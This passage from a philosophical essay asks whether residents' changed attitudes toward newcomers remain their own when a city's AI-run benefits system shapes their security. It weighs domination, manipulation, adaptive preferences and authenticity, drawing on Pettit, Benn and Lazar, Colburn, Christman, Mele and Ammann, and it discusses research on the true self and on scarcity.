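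Talk of real interests can also be condescending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Sarah Skwire argues that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller are too quick to see manipulation when people poorer than themselves make choices that the economists think are irrational. Someone who dislikes the residents' new tolerance could make the same mistake by assuming that only the benefits system could have produced it.

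### Can a benevolent controller dominate people?

The philosopher Philip Pettit avoids having to decide what people's real interests are. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that freedom means not being subject to domination, which is another party's power to interfere with you at will, whether or not they use it. His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit thinks the slave is plainly not free, because he can do as he likes only for as long as the master lets him. Yet he would count as free if freedom were simply the absence of interference.

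He supports this with an argument about flattery. A slave might charm a cruel master into treating him well, but he would still be in the master's power because he would have to keep the master's favour. The master's goodwill therefore isn't enough to make him free. The same would be true of a resident who depends on the city's system for her home and income. Even without being threatened, she might hesitate to criticise the people who run it, or speak more warmly of newcomers than she feels. The system would then produce some of the effects of variant E, even though nobody had attached a condition to the payments.

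Critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that its holder is likely to use it. On this view, if officials are certain never to cut off payments to someone who criticizes them, she has lost no freedom. In practice the two views differ less than they seem to, because officials change. Suppose each new administration has a 5% chance of misusing the system. Over ten administrations, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Even someone who cares only about the likelihood of interference should therefore worry about a power whose safety depends on the goodwill of its current holders.

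Pettit doesn't object to interference when the person affected controls it. Someone who drinks too much might give a friend the key to the drinks cabinet, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. The friend interferes by refusing to hand it over at once, but he doesn't dominate the drinker, who set the terms and can change them. Pettit thinks the same can be true of laws, if citizens share equally in controlling the government that makes them. On this view, the city may have great power over residents' conditions without dominating them, as long as they control how it uses that power.

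Domination doesn't distinguish B from A, because the officials could have the same unchecked power in both. If they did, residents in A would have reason to object before anyone misused that power. Only B provides proof that the checks are too weak, since officials gave the benefits system a private purpose and nobody stopped them.

### Small effects on many people

Benn and Lazar apply a similar concern to what they call automated influence, the use of AI to analyse people's data and target them with interventions meant to change their behaviour. They distinguish complaints about how one party treats another from complaints about the social structures that many such dealings create. If an advertiser deceives a woman, she has a complaint of her own, however few people support her. But nobody has a personal claim to a particular distribution of power, so a society has to decide together how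 much power anyone should have.

Benn and Lazar find that automated influence on any one person is fairly weak. Targeted advertisements seldom change what a given person does, and the stakes are usually low. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* also rejects the common argument that people have little or no control over such influence, and argues instead that the harm lies in what happens to their values. The evidence for these judgements is mostly about advertising, so we can conclude little from it about a system that controls someone's home.

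Small effects on individuals can still decide what happens to a whole population. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation". Suppose the city has 400,000 voters, and greater security raises support for admitting newcomers from 49% to 51%. Only 8,000 more people now support it, and perhaps none of them can tell that the system changed her mind, but the officials would have reversed the result of a referendum. On Benn and Lazar's view, each resident's complaint would still be modest, partly because an attempt with a small chance of success shows less disrespect for its target than one that is almost sure to work.

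Benn and Lazar are less concerned about the people who changed their minds than about a small group's ability to steer everyone else, which discussions of manipulated individuals tend to miss. Their concern would remain even if the influence involved no trickery. The officials in B have the ability to steer others even if each of the 8,000 changed her mind for a good reason.

Suspicion can do damage too. Benn and Lazar point out that people find it hard to deliberate with fellow citizens when they believe someone else controls those citizens' opinions, even if that belief is exaggerated. If the memo in B became public, opponents of admission might dismiss everyone who had voted for it as a dupe of the benefits system, including the 196,000 who would have voted for it anyway.

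Lazar has since made legitimate power a central theme of his work, including in Imbue's *Seth Lazar, Australian National University* (2024), a podcast interview. He describes how people can use AI systems to affect others' interests directly, to widen or narrow their options, and to shape their beliefs and desires. He thinks justifying such power requires showing that it serves a good purpose, that its holders use it in the right way, and that they are the right people to hold it. B does well on the first test, at least if tolerance is a good thing, but badly on the other two, because the officials acted in secret and nobody had put them in charge of the residents' attitudes.

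### How is this different from schools, benefits and police?

Accounts based on power may imply that too many kinds of influence are wrong. A school system decides whom children sit beside for most of the day and openly tries to make them tolerant citizens. Unemployment insurance and a police force that prevents burglaries may both make people less afraid of newcomers. If shaping values by controlling people's conditions were wrong in itself, all of these would be wrong. A critic of the city's AI system has to explain how it differs from them.

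Scale alone can't be the objection to the city's system, because a national school system reaches millions of children, far more people than live in the city. Scale raises the stakes, since a mistake in one system affects everyone at once and a two-point shift matters more among 400,000 voters than in a class of thirty. But these are reasons to supervise any large institution, not objections to the city's system in particular.

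Personalisation isn't enough either, since good teachers and social workers also treat people differently. Their reasons matter. A council that gives a longer lease to a family with a disabled child is responding to need. A system that gives longer leases to tenants predicted to warm to newcomers treats neighbours with equal claims unequally. Benn and Lazar add that personalised systems make it harder for people to act together, because they no longer share the same experience. This would be a strong objection to some versions of B, but it wouldn't apply if the city gave everyone the same security and kept its aim secret.

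Concentrated control is a more serious difference. In most cities, different offices run housing, benefits and job matching. An official who wanted to use all three to change attitudes would need the cooperation of hundreds of employees, some of whom would refuse or talk to a journalist. With one AI system, a few people may be able to do it by changing an instruction. But dividing power among many caseworkers gives each of them some power over claimants, who may have to stay on good terms with them. A system that applied published rules to everyone could reduce that kind of domination, depending on who could change the rules and whether anyone outside the office could see that they had changed.

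Public authorisation also distinguishes B from an ordinary school. Parents and voters generally know that schools teach tolerance, and they can elect people who will change the curriculum. In B the public authorised the security but not the attempt to change attitudes. Authorising both would help, but a vote is weaker evidence of consent if the system has already influenced the voters. They may support whatever city hall proposes because it pays their benefits on time. Schools have this problem too, since they educate the people who later vote on schools. Opposition parties, independent media and families limit the problem by giving people other sources of opinion. The city's system would be more worrying if it also influenced those sources.

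Benn and Lazar think that leaving this power with technology companies is a bad option, but that giving national governments the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse, because governments already have so much power over their citizens. A democratic vote to set up the city's system would therefore settle who authorised it, but not whether anyone should have that much power.

Much depends, then, on whether people can contest the power or escape it. Leaving is seldom realistic. Most families can't easily leave the state school system, and a tenant who relies on the city for her home and income is among the people least able to move. Refusing to share data may not help either. Benn and Lazar consider a case in which a model can learn enough from one user in five. Once that many people agree to share their data, those who refuse gain little, because the model can infer much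 the same things about them from the few details they can't avoid revealing. Likewise, a resident who opted out of the city's data collection could still live under policies that the system had worked out from her neighbours' responses.

People can challenge schools and police without leaving, through complaints, courts and elections. A resident in B could probably appeal if a payment were late, but her payments arrive on time. Individual appeals can't reveal what is wrong with B, because each decision looks correct on its own. To contest it, residents would need someone independent who could inspect the system's instructions and its effects on the whole population, and a public body with the power to change the instructions.

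Three of the proposed differences count most heavily against B: its control is concentrated, its aim is unauthorised, and people have no way to contest it. None of these is unique to AI. A secret programme to shape pupils' political loyalties, run by one ministry and closed to inspection, would face the same objections. If a city's AI system answered them, the city could reasonably argue that the system should be treated like any other public service.

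### Does providing security need a further licence?

Defenders of variant A can say the city needs no special permission for the effect on attitudes. People need reliable incomes and homes, voters have authorised the city to provide them, and any way of doing so may change what residents think. If the city had to get separate consent for every such change, residents who liked the old attitudes could block other people's insurance.

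John Rawls distinguished between policies that aim to favour one view of how to live and policies that merely have that effect. He thought a liberal state could avoid the first but not the second, because no set of institutions leaves every way of life equally popular. Variant A passes this test, since the city's reason for providing security would be just as good if nobody's attitudes changed.

The defence is convincing for the security and its side effects, but it doesn't justify choosing a payment schedule for its effect on attitudes when another would protect residents equally well. The city would have to defend the aim of influencing attitudes separately and in public. It might succeed, since Rawls allowed a liberal state to encourage tolerance, as schools openly do.

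Authorisation to provide people with security doesn't include permission to use it as leverage over them, either. Voters may approve a benefits system without approving an unchecked power to withdraw the benefits, and a majority that did approve that power would still leave the minority dependent on its goodwill. Even in A, where residents would have no reason to object to the security, they could reasonably demand legal entitlements and independent appeals.

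The defence also applies to variant F at first. Voters authorised the city to fill vacancies faster, and nobody foresaw that attitudes would change as a result. Once officials discover the effect, they can publish it and let the council decide whether to continue. If they stay silent because they like the effect, and keep the system running partly for that reason, F becomes very hard to distinguish from B.

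## Which of the changed attitudes are still the person's own?

If officials in variant F keep quiet about the shift in attitudes, they may wrong the residents, but their silence can't change how the residents came to hold those attitudes. Whether an attitude is a person's own is therefore a separate question from whether anyone treated her properly.

Pettigrew's *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one because their partner and their society punish people who don't. While raising the child, Holt comes to see a game that once seemed dull as a way of forming a bond, and begins to value being a parent. Other people treated Holt unjustly, yet it would be odd to tell Holt that the new values aren't their own. Conversely, if a head injury made a gentle man cruel, nobody would have wronged him, but his friends might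 well say that the cruelty wasn't really his.

In the city example, if real security lowers only the chance of harm (p) or its severity (c), a resident's new support for admitting newcomers is as much her own as her old opposition was. Her values may also be unchanged in variant C, although her opinion there rests on false figures. It is harder to tell whether her attitude is still her own when the weight she gives to outsiders (w) rises from 0.5 to 0.9, or falls as officials in variant D intend.

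### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster used a fable to explain one way an attitude can stop being a person's own. A fox finds that he can't reach some grapes, decides that they are sour and stops wanting them. The fox now has an adaptive preference, a preference formed by adjusting one's wants to the options available. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster held that this happens unconsciously, as a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Elster thought that it damages a person's autonomy.

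Elster approved of some adjustments of this kind. A woman who learns that she will never be a professional footballer might deliberately cultivate an interest in coaching, which he called character planning. But she and the fox both change what they want because of what they can't have, so he needed a way to tell the two cases apart.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three suggestions in Elster's work for how the fox's change differs from character planning, and rejects them all. The first is that the fox's change is purely causal, but character planning has causes too. The second is that it is unconscious, but so is most preference formation. For example, hardly anyone consciously cultivates a wish to sleep at the end of the day. The third is that drives produce the fox's change, whereas character planning follows a person's meta-preferences, or her preferences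 about what to prefer.

Colburn argues against this last suggestion with Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman whose upbringing taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of such disobedient wants, so she may suppress them without noticing. Her wish to be obedient could itself be a case of sour grapes if her society has no place for independent-minded women, so her preference about her preferences is no more certain to be her own than any other.

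The fox stops wanting grapes he can't reach, but real security gives residents more options, so a rise in w in variant A or B doesn't look like sour grapes. It might reverse an earlier case of it, since a resident who could never afford to be generous may have told herself that newcomers didn't deserve generosity. Variant D fits the fable better, because a tenant whose leases never last may stop wanting a settled home. Which of a resident's attitudes counts as adapted depends partly on the conditions chosen for comparison.

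### Explanations that have to stay hidden

Colburn himself proposes that the fox's preference has a covert explanation, one that has to stay hidden from the fox because it would no longer be correct if he knew it. The fox can't think "I find these grapes sour only because I can't reach them" and still sincerely find them sour. The footballer, by contrast, can explain exactly why she took up coaching and carry on.

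Another of Colburn's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Roger Crisp, is a cinema that flashes single frames of ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and think they want it because it is nice. If they learn about the frames, they may find other reasons to want ice cream, or they may see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames no longer explain a preference they sincerely hold.

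For Colburn, autonomy means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living accordingly. This requires that the person would judge the thing valuable if she reflected on it (endorsement), and that nothing prevents the reflection from being her own (independence). She doesn't have to actually reflect. For example, a scientist who gives up the piano to look for a cancer cure may never have compared the two, but she could explain her choice if asked. Covert influence violates the independence condition even when people endorse what they have come to want.

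The officials' hidden aim in variant B didn't change the resident's mind, so Colburn's test should give the same verdict on B as on A. The verdict depends on whether she could learn the true explanation of her attitude and still keep it. It is hard to believe "I care about newcomers because my payments arrive on time" about oneself without starting to doubt the attitude. "I used to be too frightened to think about anyone else" is much easier to accept, and might be equally true. If the first explanation were the only true one, her tolerance would fail the test even in A, where nobody did anything wrong. Tolerance in variant C fails either way, because the false figures reassure people only while they believe them.

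Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that Colburn's argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with preferences of this kind. Ordinary friendships give this reply some support. People often become friends because they live next door to each other, but few would give that as their reason for valuing a friend. If nearness alone explained the friendship at first, it began through a covert influence, and it is hard to see why that should matter twenty years later. Colburn could answer that by then the friend's kindness also explains the friendship, and a resident who has since got to know some newcomers could give a similar answer.

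*Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (Colburn 2015) makes a stronger claim. Preferences are authentic only if they have no covert explanation, and satisfying them makes our lives go better only if they are authentic. If so, a resident whose liking for her new neighbours had a covert explanation would gain nothing from satisfying it, which seems too harsh.

### Does the preference fit a flourishing life?

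The philosophers Martha Nussbaum and Serene Khader also consider what a person has come to want, not only how they came to want it. Nussbaum holds that every human life needs certain things, such as health, education and a political voice, and she distrusts the contentment of people who lack them. Khader similarly looks for preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that arose in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably not have formed in better conditions.

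These accounts grew out of work on poverty and development, where aid workers have to decide whether to take people's contentment at face value and can easily get it wrong. Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences*, warns against mistaking a different culture's idea of a good life, or a sensible response to bad conditions, for a damaged preference. A wife may eat last to avoid a beating, not because she thinks she deserves less food. Khader therefore starts by assuming that people generally want to flourish. *The Importance of Disambiguating Adaptive States in Development Theory and Practice* (2020) supports her general approach but argues that the word "preference" conflates several states that call for different responses. The tenant in variant D may believe that no landlord will offer her a long lease, choose a short one for that reason, stop longing for a long one, or stop thinking that a settled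 home matters, but her values have adapted only in the last case.

A standard of flourishing also lets outsiders overrule people about their own lives. Terlazzo argues that people are owed two kinds of respect and that Nussbaum's account secures only one. Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences, and thinks the person's own endorsement separates those worth pursuing from those that aren't. A man who can no longer climb mountains and comes to love chess has adapted to his options, but it would be strange to tell him that he has no good reason to play.

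In the city, the flourishing test would give others reason to question a tenant's giving up on a settled home, but little reason to question her view of newcomers, since people can flourish with either view. The test was designed to help others decide when to question a preference, not whether the preference is the person's own.

### Reacting to an attitude's history

John Christman's test relies on the person's reaction to how she acquired an attitude. In his 1991 version, quoted in Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she paid attention. Her reflection must also be minimally rational, free of self-deception and free of influences that inhibit it.

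In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman later asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the attitude if she reflected on it in light of its history. He means more by alienation than mixed feelings. She would feel that the attitude constricts her like an outside force, and would want to reject it, change it and resist its effects.

Christman imagines a revolutionary who discovers that she remains devoted to the cause only because kidnappers once tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If the discovery would lead her to disavow her devotion, she isn't autonomous in acting on it. But a man may think his parents were too strict and still accept how he turned out. Christman's test concerns what someone thinks of the trait given its history, so disapproving of the history isn't enough to fail it.

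This helps in variant B. A resident who reads the officials' memo may be furious with them, but if she asks herself whether she still wants to care about newcomers and finds that she does, the attitude is her own, even though the city wronged her. Her neighbour may read the same memo and feel from then on that her tolerance is something the city put there. On the 1991 version, both women's attitudes might fail to count as their own, since both women might have resisted if they had known what was happening. The later version handles this better, because people can resist a secret scheme for reasons that have nothing to do with its result.

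A drawback is that two people with the same history can get different verdicts. First reactions are also unreliable. Christman discusses Thomas Hardy's character Jude, who is plainly in love with his cousin but convinces himself on reflection that he feels only a friend's concern. Similarly, a resident might disown her tolerance in the week after the memo came out and recognise it as her own a month later.

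The test can also count against attitudes that nobody set out to cause. If the resident in variant F notices that her opinion of newcomers has risen and fallen with her payments for years, she may well come to see that opinion as foreign to her.

### Mele's implanted values

A simpler test is only whether the person now endorses the attitude. On a view associated with Harry Frankfurt, a desire is fully someone's own if she wants to have it, whatever its origin. A reluctant addict's desire for a drug fails this test because he wishes he didn't want the drug.

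Alfred Mele's cases, such as the one about the brainwashed academic, are meant to show that endorsing an attitude now isn't enough to make it your own. Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, retells that case with a student called Beth, whose professor has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about studying and less about everything else. She is surprised that she would rather study than go on a camping trip, but she weighs the reasons and stays home, which offends her friends. Beth wants to study and wants to have that desire, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Many people still judge that she isn't responsible for missing the trip.

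*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses another pair, Chuck and Sally. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had doubts about torturing animals, but he deliberately hardened himself against those doubts. Sally was kind until manipulators gave her values like Chuck's overnight. She then planned and carried out a murder. When they kill, the two may be alike in every way that seems to matter, yet many people blame only Chuck. In Mele's benign version, Paul acquires a good father's values overnight and takes out a loan to send his daughter to college, and many people don't give him credit for doing so.

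These judgements are about responsibility, which isn't quite the same as ownership, but they suggest that history matters to both. Philosophers disagree about which part of the history matters. Some think Sally's new values don't count as her own because another agent gave them to her. Others think the reason is that the change bypassed her ability to assess and control her values, which a freak natural event could also have done. If the second group is right, the memo in variant B makes no difference to whether the residents' attitudes are their own, and A, B and F should get the same verdict. Slow influence through security also leaves far more room for assessment than Beth had, because a resident spends years talking to neighbours and reading the news, and could reconsider at any point.

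An attitude can be a person's own even if they did not seek it. Nomy Arpaly, whom Cyr quotes, points out that ordinary people undergo conversions as inexplicable, uninvited and irrational as Beth's. New parents are an example, and most would insist that their new values are their own.

Views that depend on a person's earlier values have more difficulty with children. In another of Mele's cases, the goddess Diana creates a zygote, knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will do what she wants thirty years later. She never tampers with his character, because he has none when she acts. A child born in the city under variant B is more like Ernie than like Beth. Some philosophers think Diana's intention affects Ernie's responsibility, but Cyr notes that Michael McKenna, John Martin Fischer and Carolina Sartorio do not. By their reasoning, a child in B owns her tolerance as much as a child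 in A does.

### Ammann's three jazz lovers

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate value change nor prevent legitimate value change. She proposes that a change is legitimate to the degree that the person directs it and can slow, stop or reverse it, whether or not the new values are good.

Her three examples all end with someone loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he comes to appreciate the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular view of jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what to show next, supplies a stream of videos about it, and a few weeks later Finley is obsessed.

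Ammann regards Daniel's change as legitimate and Elsa's as illegitimate. Finley's is less clear. Unlike Daniel, Finley had no inkling to follow, the company's commercial interests shaped what appeared on the screen, and such systems can encourage compulsive use. But Finley faced nothing like the cult's methods. Ammann presents her criterion as a starting point and accepts that it will sometimes rule out good changes. For example, it would rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless people could somehow back out.

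In the city example, the criterion favours a resident who joins a community garden to meet newcomers because she suspects she has been unfair to them. It counts against variant E, where a resident who stops loses her benefits. In variant B, the officials could also adjust the system in response to any resistance, without the resident knowing there was anything to resist.

### Nobody chooses how safe to be

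Ammann's criterion has more trouble with variant A. A child has no say in whether her street is safe, and most adults have little. The resident can't slow the fall in burglaries while she considers how it is changing her opinions. She has less control over this than Finley, who can at least close the app. Yet few people who grew up in safety would disown the curiosity or generosity it allowed them. People who grew up in danger didn't choose that either, so if values had to come from chosen conditions, hardly anybody's values would be their own.

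A better question is how freely the resident can respond to her conditions. She can't decide to be less safe, but she can meet newcomers, listen to people who oppose admitting them, and change her mind. Pettigrew's essay helps explain why this freedom matters. He asks when unjust pressure on people's preferences makes their consent less than fully effective, and compares Holt with two other people.

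One woman offers you an ornament because her family punished her whenever she wanted anything for herself, and she protected herself by becoming selfless. Another agrees to risky surgery because everything she has read, watched or heard at school taught her that only a productive life has value. Pettigrew grants that both preferences are genuine, but thinks you shouldn't take the ornament and the surgeon shouldn't simply go ahead. The first woman had little room to decide for herself what to want, while the second had room but lacked other ways of thinking to draw on. Holt's situation forced them to pay attention to a child but left them to make up their own mind about what they found.

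Pettigrew's distinction suits conditions better than Ammann's criterion does, although he is asking whether others may rely on a preference, not whose it is. Open, real security leaves residents the room and the resources to think about newcomers. Variant C deprives them of accurate information. In E, a resident might train herself to feel warmly toward newcomers so that she never slips up and loses her home, much like the woman with the ornament. If E required her to spend afternoons with newcomers and didn't check how she felt about them afterwards, she would be closer to Holt.

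Reversibility also seems too demanding as a test of ownership. According to a review of his later book, *The Politics of Persons*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Christman doesn't require that people be able to revise all their commitments, because some define a person completely. A mother who could never stop loving her child is no less herself. It may still be wise to require that people can stop or reverse what an AI system is doing to them, since they can't be sure in advance which changes they will want to keep.

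The table applies the tests to residents who sincerely give outsiders less weight than before in variant D, and more in the other variants.

| Is the new weight her own? | A: open security | B: security with a secret aim | C: false safety | D: deliberate insecurity | E: benefits for attitudes | F: side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sour grapes (Elster) | Yes | Yes | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful | Yes |
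| No covert explanation (Colburn) | If it survives her learning the cause | Same as A | No | If it survives her learning the cause | Not if she deceived herself to keep her payments | Same as A |
| Fits a flourishing life (Khader) | No objection | No objection | No objection | Objects only if she gives up on her own needs | Objects only if she gives up on her own needs | No objection |
| No alienation (Christman) | Probably | Depends how she reacts to the memo | Probably not | Probably not | Depends on her reaction | Depends on her reaction |
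| Present endorsement (Frankfurt) | If she endorses it | If she endorses it | If she endorses it | If she endorses it | If she endorses it | If she endorses it |
| Did not bypass her judgement (Mele's cases) | Probably | Same as A | Doubtful | Unclear | Unclear | Same as A |
| Self-directed (Ammann) | Partly | Less than in A | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly | Partly |

### When the influence produces its own approval

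Most of these tests eventually depend on the resident's own judgment. But an influence can change both her values and her beliefs about them, which was also the problem with Noggle's standard for desires. A resident whose w has risen may endorse her tolerance, feel no alienation from it and describe its history as an escape from fear. A resident in variant D might be just as sincere in calling her old concern for outsiders naive. In both cases, the influence helped produce the approval that is supposed to show it was acceptable.

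Some invented figures illustrate how weak her endorsement might then be as evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that her tolerance is her own, and that 95% of people whose tolerance is their own endorse it. If the system would also get 95% of the others to endorse it, her endorsement leaves the chance at 50%. If it would get only 60% of them to do so, her endorsement raises the chance to about 61%. In that second case, a refusal would be more informative, lowering the chance to about 11%.

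Frankfurt's followers can deny that endorsement is evidence of anything further, because on their view endorsing an attitude is what makes it a person's own. They accept that Beth's new love of studying is her own. This is less shocking if ownership is distinguished from legitimacy, since they can still say that the professor seriously wronged Beth. But their view also implies that a brainwasher gives his victim attitudes of her own only if he is thorough enough to change what she endorses. It is hard to believe that more thorough brainwashing makes the attitudes hers.

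Christman replies that reflection doesn't count if something guarantees its outcome, such as drugs, intimidation, or an education that left the person almost no chance to raise questions. Beth's approval therefore doesn't count if the neuroscientists fixed her later reflections too. The condition doesn't rule out approval in variant A, where security may make approval more likely but doesn't guarantee it. But earlier influences shape every reflection, so someone has to decide which of them distort it. Friedman's obedient wife approves of her obedience. An outsider may say that her upbringing distorted her approval, and she may say the same about the outsider's love of independence.

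Another approach is to look for a judgement that the influence hasn't affected. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) draws attention to people's preferences about how their preferences change. A city could ask residents beforehand whether they would mind if a safer life made them more open to strangers, or if officials used safety for that purpose. Many might accept the first but not the second. But a young child can't answer, Holt would have given an answer they no longer agree with, and an adult's earlier judgement may itself be a result of fear.

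Endorsement can also be tested after the change. A resident could hear the best case against her new attitude, spend time somewhere the system doesn't operate, or read a full account of how it affected her. If she still endorsed the attitude, that would be better evidence that it is her own than a yes on a form, though a thorough enough influence could survive all three tests. Her endorsement would be much weaker evidence if the same system also chose the arguments and wrote the account.

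### Whose "true self"?

Philosophers usually test theories of ownership against their intuitions about cases. Experiments on the "true self", the part of a person that people consider deepest and most essential, give some reason to distrust those intuitions. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people's own values affect which behaviour they think reflects someone's true self. Participants were more likely to see it in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad.

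In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated two of the three studies with 803 Americans. In the first, participants read about people who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a morally neutral way, and said whether each change came from the person's true self, from their "surface self" or from neither. They chose the true self for 68% of the good changes, 54% of the bad ones and 37% of the neutral ones. The pattern had exceptions, such as the story about a boss, where 59% chose the true self for a change for the worse and 44% for a change for the better.

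In the second study, some people in the stories moved in a liberal direction, for example from sexism to belief in equality, and others in a conservative direction, for example from atheism to religion. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
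| Conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

The effect of politics was much larger than in the original study. Liberals and conservatives read the same stories, so the difference between them can't be due to what they knew about how each change came about.

A reader who favours immigration will therefore be inclined to think that residents in variant B discovered their real attitudes and that residents in variant D lost theirs. A reader who opposes it may think the reverse. One precaution is to imagine the same process producing the opposite result. For example, real security might have made residents less accepting, perhaps because they no longer needed newcomers as customers. If that makes their attitude seem less their own, the reader was probably judging the attitude rather than its origin. Ammann's examples avoid this problem because hardly anyone objects to jazz on moral grounds. Mele's mostly avoid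 it too, since many people withhold blame from Sally and credit from Paul, even though her change was terrible and his was good.

Liberals and conservatives disagree about the same change, so the results can't all be explained by saying that the true self really is good and people are detecting it. The studies collected quick judgements about strangers, whereas Christman's test depends on a person's considered reaction to her own past. That reaction may still have the same bias, because she will find it easier to accept a change as her own if she is proud of it, and in the city the system may have influenced which changes she is proud of.

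## Which conditions should attitudes be judged against?

Someone may distrust the residents' tolerance because the residents would feel differently if the city hadn't made them safer. But residents who oppose newcomers might also feel differently if they were safer.

### The symmetry argument

The argument has five steps.

1. One resident accepts newcomers because she is secure. If she were insecure, she would oppose them.
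2. Suppose that this alone makes her acceptance suspect.
3. Another resident opposes newcomers because he is insecure. If he were secure, he would accept them.
4. His opposition has the same kind of cause as her acceptance, so it is equally suspect.
5. Everyone lives with some degree of security or insecurity. By this reasoning every attitude toward newcomers that depends on it is suspect, and we have no reason to prefer one to another.

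A cause in someone's conditions therefore can't by itself discredit tolerance and leave hostility standing, or the other way round.

A debunking argument discredits a belief by pointing to its origin. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that she was given a pill designed to make her believe it. The belief could still be true, but she no longer has good grounds for it, because the pill doesn't track the truth about trees. A debunking argument therefore needs a claim about what caused the belief and a claim that such causes don't track the truth.

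Step 2 leaves out the further claim. The reassuring figures in variant C resemble the pill, but estimates of the danger (p) that follow real security or insecurity track the truth. A change in w, the weight a resident gives to outsiders, is a harder case. To discredit only her acceptance, a critic would have to show that safety is a worse guide than danger to how much outsiders matter, and to discredit only his opposition, that danger is the worse guide.

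Someone could instead conclude that all these attitudes are suspect. Dale and Saad think such sweeping arguments are arguably the least plausible kind, since rejecting an argument may be more reasonable than giving up much of what we believe. A narrower argument might target only hostility, as a relic of ancient tribal conflict, but on Buchanan and Powell's theory, openness to strangers has an evolutionary history too. Dale and Saad also warn that an AI system trained to reject attitudes with tribal origins might also reject warranted beliefs about the importance of friends and family.

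### Four possible baselines

We can call a change in w a distortion or a correction only relative to baseline conditions. Suppose a resident gives outsiders a weight of 0.9 in variant A, where the city openly provides security, and 0.3 in variant D, where it deliberately makes her insecure. The table lists invented figures for the weight she would give outsiders under four possible baselines.

| Baseline conditions | Her w there | Change in A | Change in D |
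|---|---|---|---|
| Those she has now | 0.5 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Those she would have without the AI system | 0.3 | +0.6 | None |
| Those that favour clear thinking | 0.7 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Those she would choose | 0.9 | None | −0.6 |

The best argument for judging attitudes against present conditions is that everyone can observe those conditions. Residents have also built their lives around their present attitudes, so it seems fair that anyone who wants to change those attitudes should have to justify it. But present conditions may be unjust or merely unlucky, for example if a wave of burglaries began last month. The baseline also changes over time. After ten years of D, the resident's present weight is 0.3, so a new administration that started paying benefits on time would seem to be distorting her values.

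Comparing the city with how it would have been without the AI system avoids this problem. This isolates the system's effect, which we need to know before holding anyone responsible, and researchers use comparison groups for the same purpose. But without the system, the city might have kept its caseworkers or bought different software, and each alternative gives a different baseline. In the table, the old benefits office was about to collapse and would have left residents just as insecure as D does. By this measure D changed nothing, although officials withheld the payments on purpose. The fact that a failing benefits office would have produced a weight of 0.3 also doesn't make that weight right. And nobody could confidently say what someone born under the system would have thought after twenty years without it.

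### Does safety help people think clearly?

The third baseline is attractive because people already use something like it. Few of us would hold a friend to a promise he made while drunk or in a panic. If insecurity impairs judgement in a similar way, the residents in A are like people who have sobered up.

Research on scarcity seems to support this. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan and the psychologist Eldar Shafir argue that when people have too little of something, worry uses up mental capacity and they "tunnel", concentrating on the scarce resource and neglecting everything else. A tenant preoccupied with the rent might have little attention left for what newcomers stand to gain.

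In 2013, Anandi Mani and colleagues reported that Indian sugarcane farmers did worse on reasoning tests before the harvest, when money was short, than after it, by about as much as if they had lost a night's sleep. But preparing for the harvest may also have left the farmers tired and stressed, and later studies disagreed. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) combined 26 estimates from 14 experiments and natural experiments in which people's finances actually changed. The average estimated improvement from having more money was 0.06 standard deviations, which would put about 52% of the people with more money above the median of those with less, but the data left it unclear whether there was any effect.

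The results also varied by study type. Szecsi and colleagues found moderate evidence for an effect in studies that gave people unconditional cash, and moderate evidence against one in studies that tested people before and after payday. Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday* that scarcity does place a heavier load on the mind closer to payday.

Experiments that evoke a feeling of scarcity for a few minutes have a poor replication record. O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues repeated 20 of them online with two and a half times as many participants in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research* (2021), and only four gave significant results. In *Correction for O'Donnell et al., Empirical audit and review and an assessment* (2022), the team withdrew one replication because its materials differed from the original's,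 leaving four successes out of 19. They also acknowledged that two of the 20 original effects had not been significant. Mullainathan, Shafir and two co-authors, who had also found errors in the analysis, disputed the audit as a whole in *A scarcity literature mischaracterized with an empirical audit* (2023). Correcting the errors barely changed the estimates. O'Donnell and colleagues caution that real poverty may have effects that a short online exercise doesn't.

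The main evidence for tunnelling came from a computer game called Angry Blueberries, in which "rich" players had 15 shots on each level and "poor" players had three. Poor players aimed for longer and scored more points per shot. When players could borrow shots at 100% interest, poor players borrowed more and did worse as a result. The original researchers concluded that scarcity had made poor players focus on the next shot and neglect how many shots they would have to repay.

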